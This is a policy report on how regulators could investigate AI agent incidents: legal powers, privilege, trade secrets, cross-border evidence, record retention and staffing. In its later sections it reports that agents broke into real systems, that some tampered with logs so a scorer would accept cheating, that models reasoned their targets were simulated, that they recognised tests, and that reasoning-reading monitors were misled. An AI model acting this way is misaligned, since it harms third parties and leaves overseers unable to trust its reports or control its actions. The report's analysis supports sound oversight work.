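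In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order for reports on how salt producers were complying with an earlier decree. It said the order would be valid even if the agency's motive were "nothing more than official curiosity". One company had warned that the FTC could then make car manufacturers file cars along with their reports. The Court called the example extravagant and said the agency's power would stop well short of that. For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be handing over the model itself. A law that lets investigators demand only "records" or "reports" might not cover a model's weights, so it should explicitly include access to models.

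A regulator also can't subpoena everything a company has. In 1924, the Court refused to let the FTC search all of the papers of tobacco companies "in the hope that something will turn up". A demand for all 50 petabytes of OpenAI's records would probably fail for the same reason, while a demand for the logs of particular test runs between May and July should succeed. The limits still allow fairly broad demands, since the Court has also enforced a subpoena for 15 months of a company's letters, telegrams and account books.

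Entering a company's premises is different because it may require a warrant. In 1975 a federal safety inspector visited Bill Barlow's plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the business; it had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with him in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), but it made the warrant easy to get. A judge can issue one without warning the company, and the agency needs to show only that it chose the site under reasonable standards. A policy of inspecting every developer whose model has broken into someone else's system would probably qualify.

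The warrant requirement has an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police search that found stolen vehicles in a Brooklyn junkyard. Under *Burger*, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must tell owners what to expect while limiting the time, place and scope of inspections. New York's rules for car dismantlers were fairly new, but the Court had already held in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, that the pervasiveness and regularity of regulation matter more than its age. A new AI law could therefore qualify in principle.

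Frontier AI might not qualify for the exception soon, though. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to add hotels and noted that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Little wrote in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the decision appeared to narrow the exception. Frontier AI has a better claim than hotels because of its dangers, but it is far less regulated than mining. New York's AI office would face another obstacle if legislators gave it inspectors, because the state's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution in 1992, according to a note in one edition of *Burger*.

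An AI investigator can mostly work within these rules. *Patel* requires that a company have a chance to object, and an administrative subpoena provides one. According to Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records*, an officer who reasonably suspects tampering may also seize the hotel register while a court considers the objection. An AI investigator might similarly be able to freeze a developer's logs. The Fourth Amendment therefore affects how an investigation is conducted more than how long it takes, and it blocks only careless demands.

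Federal lawsuits over demands for donor names are a newer source of delay for state investigators. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a faith-based nonprofit could go to federal court to challenge a state attorney general's subpoena for its donors' identities (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision*, 2026). A developer could hardly use that ruling to protect its test logs, but a nonprofit evaluator such as METR might use it if a state demanded its donors' names. An attorney general who wants only the transcripts can avoid such a challenge by not asking for the names.

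### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime. US companies don't have this right, and employees can't withhold company records even if the records would incriminate them. The engineer in the retailer's case would have to hand over any company messages about the open connection, but might be able to refuse to answer questions about them. The engineer would need a real fear of prosecution to refuse, because the privilege doesn't protect anyone from losing a job or a lawsuit.

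An honest mistake with a network setting is unlikely to be a crime, so the privilege against self-incrimination is more likely to matter when someone deleted logs or signed a false report, as happened at Cruise. If that person refuses to answer, the federal immunity statute lets certain agencies order them to testify with the Attorney General's approval. Prosecutors then can't use the testimony or anything it leads them to. The NTSB is one of these agencies, but Congress would have to add a new AI board, and the need for the Attorney General's approval would give the administration another way to obstruct an inquiry.

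Immunity can also ruin a prosecution. Congress gave Oliver North immunity to testify about the Iran-Contra affair, and an appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trial. An AI board should consult prosecutors before giving immunity to anyone who may have caused an incident deliberately.

EU law gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must produce documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help prove it broke the rules, but that the European Commission can't make it admit the breach. If the same principle applies to the AI Act, the Commission could ask when OpenAI's staff saw an alert and what they did next, but couldn't make the company admit that it had failed to manage systemic risk. Individuals have a fuller right to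 silence when their answers could lead to a punitive penalty. That right would matter more if the EU let the Commission summon a developer's engineers.

In both systems, the privilege against self-incrimination can block one person's testimony without stopping the investigation. Investigators can often get the same facts from logs or from a colleague who isn't at risk of self-incrimination.

### How companies route investigations through lawyers

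Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. US law also protects "work product", material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Neither protection covers the underlying facts. Investigators usually can't read what an engineer told the company's lawyer, but they can ask the engineer the same questions.

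A company that expects to be sued therefore has a reason to let its lawyers hire the forensic investigators. Capital One, a US bank, tried this after a data breach that affected about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. It discovered the breach on 19 July 2019 and hired outside lawyers the next day. Four days later the lawyers hired Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, which sent them its report. When customers sued, Capital One said the report was work product.

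The court ordered the bank to hand it over. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) sets out the test, which was whether the report would have taken much the same form without the prospect of litigation. Several facts counted against Capital One:

- It already had a contract with Mandiant for identical services. ArentFox Schiff's *Capital One Ordered to Produce Forensic Report in Data Breach Class Action* notes that this included a paid retainer for 285 hours of work in 2019.
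- It first paid for the work as a "business critical" expense and only later reclassified it as a legal one.
- It shared the report with about 50 employees outside the legal department, as well as its auditor and regulators.

In the same ruling, the judge refused to order the bank to hand over materials related to the report, according to JD Supra's *Magistrate Judge Finds Data Breach Investigation Report Not Privileged*. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* cites more protective decisions, including one about a breach at Experian, a credit reporting company. Neither a frontier developer nor an investigator can therefore be sure in advance whether the developer's forensic report will stay private.

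Capital One warned that the ruling would discourage companies from keeping an experienced security firm on call. Sullivan & Cromwell later advised companies to consider a new contract after each breach, limit who outside the legal department sees any report, and ask whether they need a report at all. A developer that followed this advice could keep the causes of a break-in from the engineers who have to prevent the next one.

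Congress could avoid much of this problem by requiring developers to write a factual account of every serious incident, including its causes as far as they know them. A developer couldn't easily claim it wrote the account because of a lawsuit if the law required one anyway. Its lawyers could still run a separate, privileged inquiry into the company's liability. The AI Incident Reporting Act would at least let a developer submit privileged material without giving up the privilege, which would remove one reason to withhold it.

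EU law gives legal communications less protection than US law does. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that communications with a company's in-house lawyers aren't privileged in a Commission investigation. If that rule extends to the AI Act, the Commission might be able to read a memo from a developer's legal department that a US investigator couldn't.

Privilege can permanently keep investigators from seeing legal advice, and disputes over which messages qualify can slow the rest of an investigation. It shouldn't stop investigators from establishing what an agent did, because server logs are created without a lawyer's involvement.

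### Trade secrets and the promise to keep them

US law lets agencies demand trade secrets, including a developer's training methods. The harder question is what the government may do with them afterwards.

The leading case concerns pesticides. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to get its products registered. It sued over a law that let the EPA publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it "takes" them by disclosing them. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on what the government had promised when it received the data:

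| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing specific about the data | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Only the limited protection in the new law | No |

Monsanto had relied partly on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. The Court said the act didn't guarantee confidentiality, because another law could authorise disclosure. Even where there was a taking, the remedy was compensation, so the lower court had been wrong to stop the EPA from using the data.

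An AI investigator shouldn't rely too heavily on *Monsanto*, because the company submitted its data voluntarily in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, while a developer that answers a subpoena gets nothing in return. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. Frontier developers might argue that their training methods deserve at least as much protection.

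Investigators should be able to see trade secrets even when they can't publish them. The 1978 pesticide law offers a useful model. It opened health and safety data to the public but generally kept manufacturing processes secret, unless the EPA found that disclosure was needed to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. An AI law could similarly let investigators publish the timeline, causes and fixes of an incident, while keeping training methods confidential except where withholding them would leave others in serious danger. Congress should set those terms before anyone collects evidence. The blanket exemption from public records laws in Moran's bill is simpler but would give the public much less information.

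### Customers' conversations

Many of the transcripts from the 2026 break-ins came from tests, so they probably contain few customer conversations. But investigators who wanted to know why a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm would need to read the teenager's conversations, which are among the most private material a company holds. They might also need other users' conversations, to find out whether the chatbot had behaved the same way before.

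The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what email and online storage providers may give the government, and investigators generally need a criminal warrant for the contents of recent messages. Courts haven't settled whether the Act covers conversations with chatbots. If it does, an investigation board with only civil powers might need the user's consent to get the contents. The teenager's family might consent, but thousands of other users wouldn't know about the request. This is one of the few places where the law might block an important line of inquiry, so Congress should address it in any bill that covers more than hacking.

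Private lawsuits show that a compromise is possible. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI in late 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI had objected that almost all of them were irrelevant. Removing names doesn't always hide someone's identity, since people tell chatbots about their employers, illnesses and marriages. An investigator could collect less by searching the conversations on the developer's computers and copying only those relevant to the incident. It should also have to delete the copies when it no longer needs them.

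### Copying the evidence or visiting it

Model weights are easy to copy once someone can reach them. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a thief could run it without the developer's safeguards. Some transcripts are dangerous too, because a record of an agent breaking into a server may contain a working method for attacking thousands of others. The 2024 break-in at CISA shows that a government's copy might not be safe.

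| | Copy the evidence to a government system | Examine it on the developer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of theft | Creates another target | Creates no new copy |
| Developer's influence | Small once the copy is complete | May see what investigators search for, or slow them down |
| Repeating the incident | Requires suitable chips and software | Can use the original set-up, if it still exists |
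| If the developer deletes the original | The evidence survives | The evidence is lost |

The best way to handle evidence probably depends on its type. Investigators should copy the relevant logs, staff messages and test settings, because these take up little space and a company might have reason to alter them. They should normally leave the weights where they are and run the model under supervision. If a transcript contains a working attack, they should store it separately from the main case file and warn whoever can fix the flaw.

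Supervised access needs rules that limit how closely the developer can supervise. An investigator with compulsory powers should be able to search the records directly instead of relying on the transcripts the company supplies, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. The EU's rule that evaluators can make a developer switch off logging would prevent the company from watching those searches. Investigators would then need to keep their own record of what they did, in case someone accused them of altering evidence.

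Moran's bill gives the Secretary 180 days to write procedures for protecting sensitive material but doesn't say whether officials should take copies or inspect it on site. Poor security could discourage companies from cooperating and cause a worse incident than the one under investigation. If access to the most dangerous material is supervised, this risk doesn't justify forgoing an investigation, though the investigation still needs careful design.

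### Evidence in another country

Australian investigators looking into the breach at Services Australia can examine the agency's servers, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence in the United States, including the transcripts, the model and the staff messages. An Australian law can apply to a US company that does business in Australia, and a local office gives officials somewhere to send a demand, but making people in San Francisco comply is much harder. A parliamentary committee can't force someone overseas to testify, so it depends on companies to send a witness, as OpenAI did.

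Foreign authorities have several ways to seek evidence from a US developer:

| Route | Who can use it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Condition access to a large market on compliance | The European Commission, in practice | A company could refuse and leave the market |
| Mutual legal assistance, in which US authorities obtain evidence for a foreign government | Police and prosecutors | It usually requires a criminal investigation |
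| A data agreement under the US CLOUD Act, which lets foreign authorities send orders straight to US providers | Australia and the UK | It covers serious crime, and orders can't target US companies or citizens |
| A request to a US court under section 1782 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code | Foreign tribunals and people with an interest in their cases | The judge can refuse |

The Commission has the strongest position because it can make refusal expensive without a US court's help. The AI Act also requires most non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. US courts generally won't collect another government's penalties, but a developer that wants to keep selling in Europe has a good reason to pay them. Australia's market is far smaller, so developers would have less reason to pay penalties there.

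Mutual legal assistance is poorly suited to most AI incidents. Australia and the United States have a treaty for criminal matters, but if nobody intended the Medicare breach, there may be no crime to investigate. The process can also be slow. In 2013, a review group that President Obama appointed estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to meet such requests.

Section 1782 is more promising for some authorities. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a US judge could order evidence for a competition complaint before the European Commission, which could rule on whether a company had broken the law. The Court held this even though the Commission had told it that it didn't want the help. An Australian no-blame board would have a weaker claim to use the procedure, because it wouldn't decide anyone's rights. The no-blame design might encourage witnesses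 to speak openly, but it could also make it harder for the board to get evidence from abroad.

US investigators face a similar limit when they seek evidence abroad. The U.S. Code lets the NTSB summon evidence for its hearings only from within the United States. A US developer usually has to produce records it controls even if they are on a foreign server, so the limit mainly affects evidence that belongs to someone else, such as Services Australia's server logs. European privacy law can also restrict what a company sends to US authorities about its European users.

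Aviation has a better system for investigations that cross borders. Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each appoint a representative, who may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and receive copies of relevant documents. A country that lost citizens in the crash can send an expert with narrower rights.

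Those rights would have helped Australia a good deal. Its representative could have asked to see the transcripts from OpenAI's June test and told US investigators what to ask the company's staff. But the aviation rule about who leads would need to change, because wreckage usually lies where the aircraft crashed, while the developer holds most of the evidence an AI agent leaves. It would make sense for the developer's country to lead on the model and the company, and for the victim's country to lead on the damage, each with a right to see the other's evidence.

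Sharing evidence wouldn't guarantee agreement. Ethiopia led the investigation of the Boeing 737 Max that crashed there in 2019, and the NTSB took part because the aircraft was American-made. The NTSB thought the final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance and published its own comments. The public could then compare accounts from two teams of investigators that had both seen the evidence.

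An agreement like this would take years to negotiate and would need a US investigator for foreign representatives to work with. The United States might also treat showing a model to foreign officials as an export that needs a licence. Until governments settle those points, borders will be the most serious limit for a country like Australia, because its investigators can be unable to get evidence that a US agency could obtain with an ordinary subpoena.

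## Can investigators preserve and understand the evidence once they have it?

Even if a court enforced every subpoena and the developer handed over all its records of the break-in at the furniture retailer, an investigation board could easily explain only part of what happened. Supporters of a board expect its staff to find the cause once they have the records, as the NTSB usually can after a crash. The network settings would show an open connection, and closing it would have kept the agent in. Explaining why the agent used the connection to attack a stranger is much harder, and it matters more because the next test network will have a different flaw.

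### What crash investigators can take for granted

Unlike a broken aircraft part, which stays broken, a model may act differently when given the same task again. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's July test. An investigator who read only one of the other 34 transcripts would have seen no unsanctioned actions.

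Good behaviour can mislead investigators too. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the systems were real. But when Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript, the model mostly carried on attacking, so the stop may have been luck.

Investigators need the exact model to rerun an incident. Developers replace their models every few months, and OpenAI had restricted access to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack before METR could query it. A newer model is a poor substitute because it can behave very differently. In an exercise that Anthropic built to resemble the break-ins, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

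Records can be incomplete or wrong. Some logs expire on schedule. METR and Redwood Research found that agents at OpenAI tried to tamper with logs so that the test's automatic scorer would accept their cheating. Developers often show outsiders a summary of a model's reasoning, written by a second model, and this summary can also mislead. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the UK institute's study of its July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found refusals to continue in 15% to 45% of such summarised transcripts, depending on the model. They think the summarising model was refusing, not the agent. Someone who read only the summary might wrongly believe that the agent had written the refusal.

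Even the full reasoning may not give the real reason for an action. In July, Anthropic described its break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its reasoning. By September, Anthropic had decided that this reasoning was biased, and regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". In one test, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses from outside systems one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Questioning the model afterwards was also unreliable, because Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

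### Sorting the causes

Ezell and colleagues designed their three classes of causes so that investigators could form hypotheses and then look for the records that would test them. Applied to the Medicare breach, with possible causes that nobody has established, the framework looks like this:

| Class | What it includes | A possible cause of the Medicare breach | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
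| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, the software that connects the model to its tools | Training that rewarded finishing a task by any route | Training documents, change logs, software logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | A request for figures that the agent couldn't find | The user's instructions, the pages and tool outputs the agent received |
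| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly | Treating a security flaw as an acceptable way to get the figures | Reasoning traces, replies and actions, with times |

The three classes of cause form a chain. Training may predispose an agent to persist, an impossible request may trigger that persistence, and the visible error comes last. Reasoning traces and actions can help investigators test causes in all three classes. Investigators rely on them most to identify cognitive errors, but traces are also the hardest records to trust.

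The framework by Ezell and colleagues has one large gap for a public investigator. It draws on methods from aviation, where a widely used classification has four levels, two of which cover the organisation and its supervisors. Their framework begins with the developer's technical choices, so it has no natural place for an alert that nobody read, or for the advice in June to let OpenAI's test continue. An investigation board should add levels for the organisation and its supervisors.

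Methods have developed slowly since then. Wei and Heim wrote in 2025 that the investigation and analysis of incidents "remain immature in AI", and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still called the field nascent. It describes how a researcher named Mylius tried to use language models to infer causes from incident reports and arrange them in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back through the events that could have produced it. A fault tree built this way will be incomplete if the reports are incomplete.

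In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 agent-related events made public between 2022 and 2026, labelled the mechanism of each, and marked where information was missing. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of the events, and 81 of those caused actual harm. They warn that this share reflects what people publish, not how risky agents are. An investigator could use a catalogue like this to check whether a failure has happened before, but it can't replace the logs.

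An international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached the draft stage in 2025. A common format would help investigators compare logs from different developers, but a standard alone doesn't oblige developers to keep them.

### The UK institute's replay

AI investigators can repeat an event hundreds of times and change one thing, which gives them a great advantage over crash investigators. The UK institute's study is the best public example.

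Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 was due to submit malicious code to a stranger's software project. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the people involved, and then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the account was older than the exercise, that the model was on the public internet, and that the attack would affect real people.

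The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the responses of outside systems. The team tested ten models at nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, with 25 runs at each level, or 225 runs per model. Separately, they asked the models direct questions about the target.

| What the institute did | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added all 16 clarifications | Continued the attack in every run |
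| Also added a section telling it not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |
| Asked whether attacking would harm a real person | Usually said yes once the summary had about four clarifications |
| Asked about the target again after each turn of the attack | Said more and more often that the target was simulated |

The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its actions. The replay therefore makes it hard to argue that Mythos 5 acted as it did because it lacked the information to see that its target was real, which had been the obvious explanation after the incident. It also shows that the obvious fix, adding more evidence that the target was real, wouldn't have been enough. Nobody could have learned this from the original transcript alone.

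Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the target was real, all of which favoured the answer that it was simulated. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited a project file that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such a file. In 12%, it cited the date being in 2026, although that date was correct. The team calls this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task.

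A wider test with 100 invented scenarios suggests that the July incident was not a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% of runs or fewer, and two never did.

There are two reasons for caution. Most models showed a gap between their answers and their actions when the team asked about harm, but only three clearly did when it asked simply whether the target was real. The team also used Claude Opus 5, one of the models under test, to classify all the results. An official investigator should have people, or another company's model, check a sample.

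The biggest difficulty is that models can recognise a test. In 89% of its runs of the wider test, GPT-6 Astra stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they suspected an alignment test much more often, so the institute couldn't tell whether they behave better in general or only when they suspect a test.

The replay also didn't show how the model came to reason this way. The institute suspects that training favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task, but it calls its evidence "relatively indirect" because it had no access to the training process. Anthropic, which had access, found no single root cause. Some training runs contained biased reasoning, but it didn't become more common during training.

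After the Hugging Face incident, METR set out what outsiders would need for a root-cause investigation, according to the news site The Decoder. They would have to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data with AI classifiers. For a more thorough inquiry, they would remove parts of the training data and study how the behaviour changed. That means training a model again, which would be very expensive at full size. A subpoena could get investigators the records on this list, but the science they rely on would still be immature.

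An incomplete explanation can still prevent accidents. The NTSB never determined with certainty what ignited the fuel vapour on TWA Flight 800. But it established that the tank could explode, and in 2008 the FAA required airlines to make such tanks less flammable. An AI board could likewise act on what the replays showed. For example, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed Mythos 5's break-in because the reasoning led them to treat it as having no real stakes. Its live blocking monitors caught the same behaviour reliably. Even without knowing where the bad reasoning came from, a board could recommend that developers not rely on a monitor that a model's reasoning can mislead.

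### What a preservation duty would have to name

Crash investigators can expect to find a recording because the law requires airlines to carry a recorder. The United States began requiring flight data recorders on large airliners in 1958. The current rules require recorders to keep the last 25 hours of data and meet standards for surviving a crash. They also list what recorders must capture, which is at least 88 measurements on airliners built since 2002.

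Even a compulsory recorder can lose evidence if the rule sets too short a retention period. The NTSB has no cockpit recording of the door plug blowout because the recorder kept only two hours of sound. In 2024 Congress required recorders on new airliners to keep 25 hours, and extended the requirement to older airliners from a later date.

Frontier developers have no equivalent rule. Companies in Canada have voluntarily committed to retaining information about incidents, as Wei and Heim note. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve forensic records, but someone would still have to decide what counts as one. The Medicare breach gives an idea of what the list would need to include:

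| What investigators would want to know | Evidence the duty would have to name | How long it had to last |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did and took | Every command and response, copies of the files it took, and Services Australia's server logs | 54 days until OpenAI had documented the breach, 88 until the agency confirmed the flaw |
| Why it broke in | Unsummarised reasoning, the exact model, its settings and its software | Several months, to allow for reruns |
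| Whether training encouraged it | Training records and notes on each change to the model | From before the breach until the end of the inquiry |
| Why nobody noticed in June | Monitor settings, alerts and a record of who opened them | At least 54 days |
| Why the notice took 29 days and was wrong about credentials | Staff messages, drafts and the investigators' notes | From the first internal report until the end of the inquiry |

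Under a 30-day limit, the first and most important item would have been gone before anyone at OpenAI knew to look for it. Six months, which the EU will require for high-risk systems, is better but still too short, because Anthropic did not find its fourth break-in, which happened in January, until August. Two years would be a reasonable minimum for records of a developer's own tests.

Storage is affordable. Cloud companies list ordinary storage at roughly $20 per terabyte a month. At that rate, the 50 petabytes that OpenAI is searching would cost about $1 million a month to keep. A slow archive would cost about $50,000 a month, so what OpenAI spends on one day of searching would pay for ten months of archiving. A copy of a two-terabyte model costs almost nothing to store, though the developer also has to guard it and keep software that can run it.

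Loss of privacy is a more serious drawback. Keeping test records for two years would expose few private conversations, but keeping all customers' chats that long would create a huge store of intimate material. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer some customers agreements to keep none of their data. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period, which a developer would extend when something needs investigating, and longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money.

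Congress could require developers to keep test records for two years and customers' conversations for a much shorter period, with a duty to preserve relevant conversations after an alert, a complaint or an official notice. Some incidents in ordinary use would then come to light too late to investigate, but that is acceptable. Aviation offers a model for handling the conversations that investigators do read. US law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio to the public but lets it publish a transcript of the relevant parts.

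### Who would do the work?

The existing bodies differ a great deal in size:

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB | About 400 | About $140 million in 2024 |
| US Chemical Safety Board | 44 in late 2025 | $14 million for 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 30 technical staff in May 2024, and more since | About £66 million for 2025–26 |
| EU AI Office | About 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety | Part of the European Commission's budget |

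These comparisons are imperfect. The NTSB relies on outside experts as well as its own staff. The UK institute mostly tests models and the AI Office mostly enforces rules, so neither can assign all its staff to investigations.

Still, a small team can do a lot. The institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The replay study came out 87 days later with six named authors, who had run the incident 2,250 times and the wider scenarios about 3,300 times. By comparison, the NTSB often takes more than a year to investigate a major crash. But the team had access to the full reasoning of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off. A board with a generous budget and no right to run the models would have learned much less.

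A new body might struggle to hire such people. The general US federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, and frontier developers pay their best researchers several times that. But it is encouraging that UK AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2025 it advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. It also offers priority access to leading models and plenty of computing power, which a board that only read logs couldn't offer.

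Not everyone on the staff needs to have trained a frontier model. Experienced accident investigators, for example, know how to interview a frightened engineer. Better tools should help too. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists Transect, free software that the institute released this year for following an agent's work and checking an interpretation against the transcript. People who can design a replay and interpret a training record are scarce, but a board might manage with ten of them. Congress could exempt those posts from the normal pay scale, as it has done for several financial regulators.

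The Chemical Safety Board spends about $320,000 a year per employee, including overheads. A 50-person AI board that spent twice as much per employee, to cover higher salaries and computing, would cost about $32 million a year. OpenAI spends that much about every nine weeks on searching its own records.
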